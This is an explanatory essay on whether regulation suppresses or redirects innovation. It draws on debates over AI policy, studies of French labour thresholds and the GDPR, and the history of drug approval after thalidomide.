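# Does Regulation Channel Technological Progress or Suppress It? Historical Cases, Crypto and AI

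## What the two sides claim, and the terms needed to compare them

Regulation means binding public rules on how firms make, sell or use a product or service, with penalties for breach. Subsidies, taxes and patents also influence inventors, but they don't count as regulation here. Innovation means a new product or process that has been brought into use, so an invention that nobody adopts does not count. Rich countries passed most of their rules on safety, health, the environment and consumer protection from the 1960s onwards (Larouche and Yu, 2025, *Between Permission and Protection*), and people still disagree about how such rules affect innovation.

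One side says regulation suppresses technological progress, either by diverting money and time from new products to compliance or by banning products outright. The other side says regulation channels progress by moving effort out of harmful products and into better ones. Both sides now apply their arguments to artificial intelligence (AI) and appeal to history. Some people also cite the crypto collapses of 2022, when several large dealers in digital tokens failed and their customers lost money, as proof of what happens without rules.

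### The claim that rules suppress innovation

US Vice President JD Vance made this claim to heads of state and company chiefs at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said excessive regulation of AI "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and hoped for more of a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, according to Dmitracova in *Excessive regulation could 'kill' AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that he also ranked AI with that invention and promised to cut red tape. The worry is partly about timing, since a young industry may be easier to kill than an old one. In the quoted remarks, Vance does not say how to tell when regulation becomes excessive.

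A fuller version comes from Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He summarizes economic history as "You will only get as much innovation as you allow," and argues that governments choose between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, the law presumes a new product is harmful until its maker proves it safe. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may launch a product, and the authorities step in if harm appears.

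His evidence is American telecommunications. For most of the twentieth century, regulators governed telephones and broadcasting through licences, price controls and limits on which businesses a company could enter, and innovation in telephones often meant a longer cord or a handset in another colour. In the 1950s federal regulators steered television licences towards local stations, and DuMont could not establish itself as a national network. Viewers waited another thirty years for a fourth network, Fox. Computing, by contrast, was "born free", since Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a new machine or program.

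This comparison is better than many because both industries grew up in one country with the same banks and courts. It is still imperfect, because broadcasters had to share a scarce radio spectrum, a constraint software writers did not face. Defenders of regulation also draw the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the government's break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984 opened the way for the internet. Thierer himself would keep product recalls, consumer protection law and the courts, and he objects chiefly to requiring permission in advance.

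### The claim that rules steer it

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Anu Bradford (2024), a law professor at Columbia, argues that governments do not face an inevitable trade-off between regulating technology and having more of it. She says that lenient rules are not necessary for a thriving technology industry and that strict rules do not inherently prevent one. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025) include the article among the papers that Democratic members submitted for a hearing on AI regulation.

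Bradford's best short example is Apple. In April 2021 the company began asking iPhone users whether they wanted other firms' apps to track them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, later disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its shares fell 26 per cent. Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply, which suggested that privacy had become profitable. The example is weaker evidence about regulation than it looks, because Bradford herself describes Apple's privacy practices as both a business strategy and a response to European law. She also relies on the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that a demanding rule can push firms towards technology that more than repays the cost of complying.

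Gilad Abiri, of the Peking University School of Transnational Law, attacks the argument for deregulation from its conclusion backwards. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win the race for AI. The belief holds, he says, only if three assumptions are all true:

- a burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that rivals cannot soon close;
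- safety rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race;
- getting there first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

Only the second ground is about innovation. A reader could therefore accept everything Vance says about rules slowing AI and still reject his policy on the first or third. Abiri also disputes the second, and favours "channeling innovation through governance frameworks that enhance both safety and progress". As a historical example, he says that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, though subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped.

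The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Vance objects to excessive regulation, Thierer accepts a role for courts and recalls, and Bradford concedes that digital rules sometimes impede innovation, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* notes. They still disagree about which rules channel progress, which suppress it, and by how much.

### Permission first, or correction afterwards

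Thierer's two defaults have counterparts in existing law. Larouche and Yu call these the protective and the permissive approach. They divide innovation into an invention, its diffusion through society, and its impact. The protective approach holds up diffusion until somebody has examined the impact. It requires prior approval, which is a duty to show a regulator that a product is acceptable before anyone may sell or use it. This approach needs a legal definition of the products it covers, a ban on selling them without authorisation, criteria for granting authorisation, a programme of tests, and monitoring after the sale. Medicines and commercial aircraft are the fullest examples. The permissive approach lets a product spread without prior examination, and it applies unless the law makes an exception.

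Prior approval is meant to keep harmful products out, but it may also block some good ones. The permissive approach lets good products through at the risk of admitting some harmful ones. Which mistake is worse depends on the product, and above all on whether anyone can undo the harm.

Much regulation fits neither description. A performance standard sets a result a product must meet, such as an emissions limit, and lets the maker choose the method. A design standard prescribes the method. Liability, a duty to pay for harm after it happens, does not require a firm to get permission, but it still changes what the firm expects to earn.

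### Five effects a rule can have

"Stifling" and "channelling" are too coarse to test. A rule can act on innovation in five ways, and each leaves different traces.

| Effect | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Innovation that would have happened does not happen anywhere | It never appears, even years later or abroad |
| Delay | The same innovation arrives later | The regulated market eventually catches up |
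| Redirection | Effort moves from one kind of innovation to another | The mix changes, whatever happens to the total |
| Displacement | The activity moves to another jurisdiction | A fall at home matches a rise elsewhere |
| Enabling effect | Innovation or adoption happens that would not have happened without the rule | Buyers or investors enter a market they had avoided |

"Channelling" means redirecting innovation, whether or not the result is good. *Regulation and Innovation*, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's review of the evidence for the British innovation agency Innovate UK, distinguishes compliance innovation, in which firms invent ways to meet a rule, from circumventive innovation, in which they invent ways round it. It associates circumventive innovation with narrowly drawn rules. When regulation enables innovation, it often does so by building trust or by ending regulatory uncertainty,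 which means not knowing what the rules are, what they will be, or how officials will enforce them.

One law can have all five effects. Suppose a country begins to require approval for new medical tests. One company drops a test for a rare disease because sales would never cover the trials. Another launches two years late. A third turns its laboratory to wellness gadgets that fall outside the legal definition, and a fourth sells abroad first. Hospitals that had distrusted the whole field start buying the approved tests. The question of whether this law stifles or channels innovation has no single answer. Thierer's own example also shows why the labels matter. By his account, the licensing rules suppressed DuMont but delayed a fourth television network, which arrived thirty years later.

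All five definitions depend on a counterfactual: what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes. A drop in the number of new products after a law takes effect proves little if the number was already falling. A law can also suppress new products while their number rises, if it would have risen faster without the law.

### Two projects and four rules

A small example shows how much depends on a rule's design. A firm can do one of two projects. Project A earns the firm 10 and harms other people by 8, so its value to society is 2. Project B earns the firm 7 and harms others by 1, so its value to society is 6.

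| Rule | Firm's choice | Firm's gain | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 | 2 |
| Harm capped at 2; complying costs 2 | B | 7 − 2 = 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Harm capped at 2; complying costs 8 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Full liability for harm | B | 7 − 1 = 6 | 6 |

Without a cap on harm, the firm picks A because the harm falls on others. The cap rules out A, and what the firm does next under that same cap depends on the cost of compliance. If compliance is cheap, the firm moves to B, which is redirection. If compliance costs 8, B would lose money, so the firm does nothing, which is suppression if no other firm takes up the project.

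If compliance costs *c*, society gets 6 − *c* from project B, which is more than the 2 it gets without regulation only if *c* is below 4. But the firm will pursue B until *c* reaches 7. If *c* is between 4 and 7, the rule redirects the firm but leaves society worse off than no rule would. Evidence that a law changed the direction of innovation is therefore not enough to show that the law was beneficial.

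Liability does best in the table because it makes the firm count the harm without any paperwork. That result assumes victims can trace the harm, sue, and collect. If the firm expects to pay for only a fraction *p* of the harm it does, it earns 10 − 8*p* from A and 7 − *p* from B, so it prefers B only when *p* exceeds three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. A firm that expects to be bankrupt before the claims arrive will choose A. Real liability law can also deter too much. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite work by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in which strict liability may deter radical innovation, while moderate liability can encourage it by giving consumers confidence in new products.

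The example leaves out an important benefit, what other people learn from new technology, and including it helps Thierer's side. If project A also gave rival firms knowledge worth 5, its value to society would be 7, more than B's 6, and both the cap and full liability would push the firm towards the less valuable project. A regulator rarely knows the value of that knowledge in advance, and the firm usually doesn't either.

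### How to count innovation

Researchers cannot observe "value to society" either, so they count something else.

Patents record inventions, many of which are never used. Patent counts can also produce odd rankings. Bradford cites Europe's low share of AI patent applications as a sign that it trails, but in the figures she draws on, East Asia and the Pacific account for 62 per cent, North America for 17 per cent, and Europe and Central Asia for 4 per cent. Judged by patents alone, American AI would also appear far behind.

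Spending on research and development (R&D) measures the resources put into innovation rather than the results, so a rule that demands more testing can raise it without producing anything new. Findings on R&D also differ by type of regulation. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that heavier regulation of product markets was associated with lower R&D spending in the rich countries of the OECD, while antitrust regulation was associated with higher R&D intensity in the G7. Both findings may be right, since they concern different kinds of rule.

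Counts of new products come closer to innovation as defined above, but they give a copy the same weight as a breakthrough. Bradford makes this objection to a study that found fewer phone apps after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Firm entry, the number of companies starting up in a field, leaves out what existing companies invent. It also counts a swindler the same as a useful business, so a rule that kept out only swindlers would look harmful. Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies for a share of ownership, depends on interest rates and fashion as well as law. It also moves easily between countries, so displacement can be mistaken for suppression.

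None of these measures subtracts harm. In the example, A and B each count as one new product, and A would probably attract more investment because it is more profitable. The gain from 2 to 4 would therefore show up as no change or as a loss. Bradford adopts a related distinction from the legal scholar Richard Stewart between market innovation, whose benefits a firm can sell, and social innovation, whose benefits, such as cleaner air, it cannot sell. The timing of the measurement also matters. Bradford cites research by the economist Knut Blind in which the effects of regulation are often negative in the short term and can turn positive later.

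### Why Europe against America is a poor test

The most popular evidence in the debate is a comparison between the EU, which has strict digital rules and few technology giants, and the United States, which has looser rules and more of them. Andrew McAfee of MIT, quoted by Bradford, concludes that regulation causes the difference: "more upstream governance translates to less downstream innovation".

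Bradford accepts that European technology companies lag behind American ones. European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's seventy largest platforms, and American companies for 73 per cent. Of the hundred most valuable private start-ups in January 2024, fourteen were European, and six of those were British. But she disputes that regulation explains the gap, and offers four other explanations.

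The first is a fragmented market. The EU has twenty-four official languages, and in 2015 only 4 per cent of the digital services its residents consumed crossed a border. A founder of the Danish ticketing company Billetto complained that his home market was half the size of London. The other three, in The Regulatory Review's summary, are capital, bankruptcy and immigration. European start-ups depend on bank loans, while American ones raise venture capital, and banks dislike risk. European bankruptcy law favours creditors, which makes failure expensive for a founder. And the EU has no unified visa scheme that would let skilled foreigners work and move freely among its member states.

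She also argues that strict regulation cannot explain why no European Google appeared in the years when Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) began, because the EU had little digital regulation then. Its 1995 data protection directive was weaker than today's law, and a directive of 2000 shielded online platforms much as American law did. The European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google only in 2010. The stricter rules that came later might still help to prolong the absence of a European Google.

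Among the critics, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in 2015 that the 1995 directive had already done damage, and that if the whole world had followed it strictly "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". Anupam Chander, another legal scholar, holds that privacy law "hobbled" European internet start-ups while American law left American ones alone. If they are right, European law was less permissive in those years than it appears.

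Bradford's own list raises a second difficulty, because part of the fragmentation she describes is itself regulation, such as French requirements on software updates and warranties, or obligations on video services that differ between member states. These are binding rules on how firms sell a product. They support the view that twenty-seven rulebooks hold innovation back, even if one common rulebook would not. Bankruptcy and immigration law fall outside the definition of regulation that most people in this debate use, but Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's review classifies bankruptcy law as "institutional regulation". Whether regulation explains the gap therefore depends partly on how regulation is defined.

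Bradford also observes that EU rules have mainly targeted American giants, which kept innovating. She grants that they might have innovated even more without the rules, which nobody can observe. Their survival is also weak evidence of how a small European rival would fare, because compliance burdens small firms more, as she accepts elsewhere. She does not claim to have measured how much each of her four causes contributes.

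Both explanations predict China's success, so its case does not settle the matter. China regulated its technology companies lightly until recently and produced giants such as Alibaba, whose co-founder Jack Ma credits the lack of early internet regulation. But it also has a huge and fairly uniform home market.

We cannot separate at least five candidate causes by arguing over two or three very large cases. A better test compares firms that differ in little except whether the rule applies to them. Laws that apply only once a company reaches a certain size make this possible, because firms just below and just above the threshold borrow from the same banks and use the same bankruptcy courts.

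## Compliance costs and the amount of innovation

Before 2018, French labour law imposed several duties at once on a company that reached 50 employees. The company had to set up a works council, spend a minimum share of its revenue on training, share profits with its staff, and draw up a plan with the labour ministry before any collective dismissal. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) calls this "a veritable tsunami of labour laws".

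None of these duties concerns technology, yet they can still reduce innovation. A successful new product usually makes a company grow, so a cost triggered by growth works like a tax on success. Compliance also diverts staff and money from development, especially at small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. An annual audit costing €50,000 would take 5 per cent of revenue at a firm that earns €1 million, but only 0.05 per cent at one that earns €100 million.

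### The French threshold of 50 employees

The same three economists measured the growth tax in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (*American Economic Review*, 2023). They matched patent filings to the tax records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, all of which had between 10 and 100 employees when the records began. Only 4,084 filed a patent. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with firm size, drops just below 50 employees, and then climbs again more slowly. The economists found no such slowdown at 50 employees in data from Britain or the United States, where labour duties do not jump at that size.

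The dip alone proves little, because firms that choose to stop at 49 employees may be less ambitious in other ways. So the paper also examines how firms respond when foreign demand for their products grows for reasons outside their control. A firm already exporting cars to China in 2000, for example, gained from the boom in Chinese car buying. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a market 10 per cent larger raised patenting by about 1.1 per cent two years later. Patenting rose far less at firms with 45 to 49 employees, and this gap remained when the analysis allowed for each firm's own trend in patenting.

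The national figure comes from a model in which each firm owns several product lines and a successful innovation adds one more. The labour rules act as a tax of about 2.6 per cent on the profits of any firm with 50 or more employees, and a firm that crosses the threshold pays it on all its lines, including existing ones. With the values used in the model, a firm of 50 employees has about fourteen lines, so crossing the threshold costs it 2.6 per cent of the profit on fourteen lines, or about 37 per cent of what the new line earns. The effect on firms just below the threshold is large because the rate of innovation in the model varies with the square of the expected gain.

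| Size of firm | Share of a new line's profit the firm gains | Innovation per line, compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 50 employees | 100% | Unchanged |
| One innovation short of 50 | About 63% | About 60% lower |
| Above 50 | About 97% | About 5% lower |

Adding up these effects across the economy, Aghion and colleagues conclude that the rules lower French innovation by about 5.7 per cent. The 2021 version of their working paper put the loss at 5.4 per cent. The published figure implies annual growth of 1.62 per cent instead of 1.72 per cent, and a welfare loss of at least 2.2 per cent of consumption. Four fifths of the lost innovation comes from existing firms innovating less at any given size.

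The evidence at the threshold is much firmer than the national figure. The estimated size of the tax comes from how patenting rises with employment. The slope is 1.801 for firms below 45 employees and 1.709 for firms above 50, and the gap between these slopes is smaller than the standard error of the first, 0.105. When this imprecision is taken into account, the middle half of the estimates runs from a loss of 1 per cent to a loss of 10.5 per cent. Different assumptions about how readily research spending turns into patents give losses between 2.9 and 9.2 per cent. The calculation also includes only the costs of the rules, and leaves out the possible benefits of job security and a say for employees in running the firm.

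### Why only minor inventions disappeared

The French loss consists almost entirely of minor inventions. There was no significant drop near the threshold in the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most, but there was a large drop in the rest. A measure of novelty that compares the wording of each patent with earlier patents in its field shows the same pattern. This is a useful check because the measure barely correlates with citations (0.1).

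This happens because the new duties arrive all at once when a firm crosses the size threshold. An improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 brings all of the duties but only a little extra profit, while a breakthrough that takes it to 80 brings the same duties and much more profit to pay for them. A firm that crosses the threshold therefore has reason to cross it by a wide margin. Because minor inventions add less to growth, the loss is slightly smaller, at 5.3 per cent, when the model includes both minor and breakthrough inventions.

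The rules also redirected innovation towards labour-saving technology, though no legislator intended this. Because the threshold counts employees, a firm can grow and stay below 50 by using machines to raise output instead of hiring. When demand rose, firms just under the threshold filed more automation patents and fewer patents of other kinds. It is harder to say whether the missing minor inventions count as suppression, because the study covers only France and firms elsewhere may have made some of them.

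### Apps after the GDPR

Since 25 May 2018, the GDPR has applied to any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. To comply, firms must show a lawful ground for using the data, protect it, and delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. Because the law covers almost everybody, researchers have struggled to find unaffected firms for comparison.

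*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 650 German app developers conducted in October 2019. Eighty-five per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent of extra costs, while 36 per cent said they did not know the law's details well enough. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey may understate the effect because it could reach only developers who were still in business.

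The main part of the study tracks 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. Within about a year, a third of all apps had gone. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

The study had no control group, so it compared apps by their developers' home country. In the following year, 42.1 per cent of EU-made apps disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else was removing them.

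In a response to the paper, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that a Google purge of outdated apps caused the losses. It was Google's first large purge, after ten years without one, and it began at about the same time as the GDPR. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store held steady in the quarter the GDPR took effect, then resumed a slow decline that had begun in 2016. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policies because of their timing, but they do not discuss this purge. They also note that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to vanish within a quarter (29.7 per cent against 15.6). That fits the Oxford explanation equally well, since Google was also removing apps that collected personal data without a privacy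 policy.

The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because by late 2018 the number had halved on Apple's store as well, which Google's cleanup of its own store cannot explain. But the decline began on both stores before the law took effect. The paper attributes this to developers anticipating the law. It could also mean that a crowded market was becoming less attractive, and without a control group it is impossible to tell how much of the 47 per cent fall was due to each.

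### Were the lost apps worth having?

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that the vanished apps were junk or spied on their users. The evidence largely supports this reply for the apps that left the store, which made up a third of the total but only about 3.3 per cent of usage. Bradford's objection to counting apps is valid for this group.

It works less well for apps that never appeared. If developers could predict success, higher costs would lead them to drop only the apps that few people would have used. Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing apps launched before and after the law.

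| Measure of apps launched after the GDPR | Change |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Popular apps became scarce almost as fast as unpopular ones, which suggests that developers are poor judges of what will succeed. If developers cannot predict success at all, the authors estimate that consumers eventually lose about 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps. If developers have the slight foresight that the second and third rows imply, the loss is 17.5 per cent. The loss is also smaller if apps are close substitutes for one another. For all these estimates, the authors assume that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps.

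An app's popularity does not show whether it was intrusive, since an app with 100,000 users can sell their location data as easily as one with ten. The share of new apps requesting sensitive data fell from roughly 50 to 44 per cent, partly continuing an existing trend. Using other researchers' valuations, the authors estimate that the gain in privacy was worth between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from the missing apps. The comparison is uncertain because they distrust their own conversion of app use into dollars. If the true benefit from apps were less than 28 per cent of their estimate, the market would have had too many apps before the law, and losing some would have been a gain.

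### Investment and profits

Venture capital offers a better comparison group, because investors also fund start-ups outside the EU. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European ventures got fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the working paper found that the number of deals fell 17.6 per cent and the money per deal fell 39.6 per cent relative to American firms.

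The estimated fall in European investment is relative to investment elsewhere. A later headline figure was a 36 per cent fall, but MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* also reports that European investment was flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere grew by half, which amounts to a relative fall of a third. The study's main weakness is therefore that anything else that raised investment elsewhere, such as American tax cuts or enthusiasm for Chinese start-ups, would look like damage from the GDPR. In its favour, the gap was widest for new ventures, ventures that rely on data, and ventures that sell to consumers, where one would expect a privacy law to hurt. The gap was also much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018.

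Some of the change is in who invests as well as how much. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that established American investors became less likely to lead a group of backers in European deals or to fund a venture alone. Start-ups could lose these investors' evaluation as well as their money, since lead investors do most of the work of evaluating a start-up.

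*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper covering 61 countries and 34 industries, is the most-quoted source on how the GDPR affected profits. It measured exposure to the law by the share of output that each country's industry sold to the EU, then compared more exposed with less exposed companies before and after 2018. On average, companies that targeted EU markets lost 8 per cent of their profits and 2 per cent of their sales, according to a summary in The Living Library's *The GDPR effect*. The difference suggests that the law raised costs more than it drove away customers.

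The published article of the same title (Frey and Presidente 2024) is more modest. It reports that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent and that their sales did not fall. The data deposited with it cover 31 countries and 22 industries. The draft's 8 per cent and the article's 2.1 per cent describe different groups of firms, so the second figure does not simply correct the first, but the 61-country result comes from a draft. Profit is also an indirect measure of innovation, since a firm can earn less and develop just as much, at least for a while.

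*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) cites two studies in which small firms exposed to the GDPR lost sales and, to a greater extent, profits, while large firms did not. It also cites evidence that the market for web technology became more concentrated, which benefited the firms that already dominated it. A fixed compliance cost would produce both results.

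### German firms, and a conflict with the French result

Blind and colleagues also did the study that comes closest to measuring innovation itself. They used the German innovation survey, in which firms report every year what share of their sales comes from new products. In 2019, firms also reported whether data protection rules had helped or hindered their innovation in the previous three years. The study compared firms that reported either effect with similar firms that reported none, using data on 6,190 firms from 2011 to 2020.

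Total sales of new products did not change significantly, but the mix did. Products that were new to the firm but already on the market gained 1.8 percentage points of sales. Products that were new to the market, which the authors call radical, lost 0.9 points, a large drop given that they made up only about 2 per cent of the affected firms' sales. The loss was concentrated in firms with fewer than 20 employees and in firms under 16 years old. There was no significant effect among firms with 100 or more employees.

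The main weakness is that managers sorted themselves into the two groups. A manager who had just abandoned an ambitious project was probably more likely to say that the rules got in the way, which would exaggerate the loss. The groups showed no difference in trend before 2018, and a test that treated 2014 as the law's start date found no effect. These checks make a long-standing difference between the groups unlikely, but they do not rule out this bias in the managers' answers. The results also stop in 2020, too early to show whether the radical projects were cancelled or only delayed.

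In France, compliance costs reduced incremental innovation and spared the radical kind, while in Germany the reverse happened. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies define innovation. The French study counts patents, which are granted only for inventions that are new to the world. If a software firm with 30 employees adds an account page of a kind its rivals already offer, the German survey can count it as an incremental innovation, but the French data would not include it. Much of the innovation that increased in Germany was of this kind, and the French study could not have detected a fall in it.

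A French firm could avoid the labour rules by staying small, so it gave up small innovations that would have pushed it just over the size threshold. Staying small does not exempt a firm from the GDPR, so firms had to review their data and computer systems. Blind and colleagues think this review led to improvements in existing products but occupied the staff who would have developed new ones. In a separate survey of German information and knowledge-intensive firms in early 2020, 51 per cent had needed outside consultants to comply, and 36 per cent said the review had improved their IT routines. The law may also have restricted the data needed for radical innovations, almost a fifth of whose German sales in 2018 depended on AI methods. Regulatory uncertainty in the law's first years probably favoured safe projects too.

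These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other. Another reason for caution is a study of multinational companies by Griffith and Macartney, cited by Aghion and colleagues, in which stricter job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. This matches the German finding, even though the study concerns the same field of law as the French one. It seems safest to conclude that compliance costs change which innovations firms pursue, and that the direction of the change depends on what triggers the cost and how researchers define "radical".

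### The privacy technology industry

Supporters of the GDPR hoped that it would create business as well as costs by making privacy something firms could sell, and to some extent it did. *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, by Martin, Matt and colleagues, examined start-ups while the law was coming in. According to Blind and colleagues' summary of the findings, the law stimulated privacy-related innovation and raised demand for compliance software and encryption, but also led some firms to abandon products.

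In the German survey, the firms that fit this description are the 4 per cent or so that said data protection rules had helped them innovate. They were more often in information technology and consulting. The share of their sales that came from new products rose by 3.9 percentage points, but the gain came from incremental products, and Blind and colleagues suspect that many of these were updates that helped customers comply. They found no rise in radical innovation, though the Porter hypothesis had led them to think one was possible. Almost eight times as many firms said the rules had hindered their innovation.

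None of these studies measures how large the privacy technology industry became, or how much of its work protects people better rather than just producing paperwork. A consultant's revenue from a GDPR audit is a compliance cost for the client, so growth in such services is weak evidence that the regulation enabled innovation.

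## Approval before sale: drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors

Under prior approval, a firm cannot launch a product until a regulator permits it. French labour law and the GDPR made new products more expensive to develop, but firms could still launch them without permission. A drug company must pay for years of tests before it can sell a new drug, without knowing whether the regulator will approve it.

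A regulator can approve a harmful product or hold back a good one. It holds back good products by refusing them, taking years to decide, or demanding tests so expensive that nobody applies. Even strict approval does not prevent all harm. Larouche and Yu cite an estimate that adverse reactions to medicines kill about 200,000 people a year in the EU.

Harmful approvals are much easier to notice than harmful delays or abandoned drugs. A patient injured by a drug can be identified, has a prescription for it and may have a lawyer. A patient who dies because a drug came three years late usually doesn't know that it could have come sooner. If a company abandons a drug halfway through development, even the doctors of the patients it might have helped may never hear of it. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, point out that companies make these decisions in private. Hooper,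 a consultant to drug companies, has advised clients to stop work on drugs for brain cancer, ovarian cancer and haemophilia.

This difference in visibility can distort decisions even if every official is honest. Suppose a new drug will save 100 people if it works and kill 100 if it does not. A regulator who counts all deaths equally should approve it once the chance of success passes 50 per cent. But suppose the public blames officials four times as much for a death caused by an approved drug as for a death that an unapproved drug would have prevented. Officials who want to avoid blame will then wait until the chance of success reaches 80 per cent. They will hold back every drug with a chance between 50 and 80 per cent, although those drugs would save lives on average.

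### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, before doctors recognised the danger in the early 1960s. The United States had twelve known victims. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had not approved it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962.

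American law already required evidence of safety. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days. Kelsey declared the application incomplete, which kept it pending. Hooper and Henderson give a less heroic account, based on one former colleague's recollection, in which she had mislaid part of the file and asked for more information partly to hide the loss.

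Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the profits of drug companies, and his bill to regulate them was going nowhere. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, describe them, the amendments made four main changes:

- companies had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe;
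- they had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving a drug to people;
- the FDA gained control over advertising claims;
- automatic approval after sixty days came to an end.

Hooper and Henderson call the law a non sequitur. They argue that thalidomide worked as its makers promised but was unsafe, and that the 1938 act already covered safety. They are right about the efficacy requirement, but they leave out the law's safety measures, which ended automatic approval and added control over human trials.

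They also cite two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the tests required after 1962 would have missed the danger, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed it. If so, delay rather than testing protected American babies. The FDA learned about the deformities from Germany and Australia, where the drug was already on sale. Waiting can protect a country in this way only if other countries sell a new drug first.

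### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. He counted only compounds that nobody had sold as drugs before, known as new chemical entities, and excluded new doses and new combinations of old drugs. He assumed that companies introduce drugs in response to demand, which he measured with figures such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments.

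According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman concluded that the law had reduced the number of new chemical entities from 41 a year to 16, or by about 60 per cent. He also found that the American figure fell by 54 per cent relative to the British one.

A fall in the number of new drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that quality had improved. If the FDA was screening out ineffective drugs, the drugs it approved should have held their sales better over time than earlier drugs had, because fewer would disappoint doctors and patients, but he found no such improvement. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective even accounted for a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. He found little benefit to offset the loss of new drugs, and estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to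 a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine, puts the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

### Was the law to blame?

Peltzman's forecast included only demand, so anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 counted as an effect of the law. Grabowski and his co-authors list several other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries during the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have paid for it even without the law, to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide itself frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

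The decline also started too early for the amendments to explain all of it. The same economists estimated that the number of new drugs per dollar of American research was already falling by about 10 per cent a year before 1960, although this figure is imprecise. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress that approvals of new drugs were also falling in England, France and Germany, and described this as the normal course of a maturing industry.

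Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British children. In 1963 Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale, but it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

| Period | New drugs per dollar of research, United States (1966–70 = 100) | United Kingdom (1966–70 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
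| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell nearly sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and nearly threefold in Britain. After Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's. Both patterns suggest that the efficacy rules contributed to the decline, but that something else did too.

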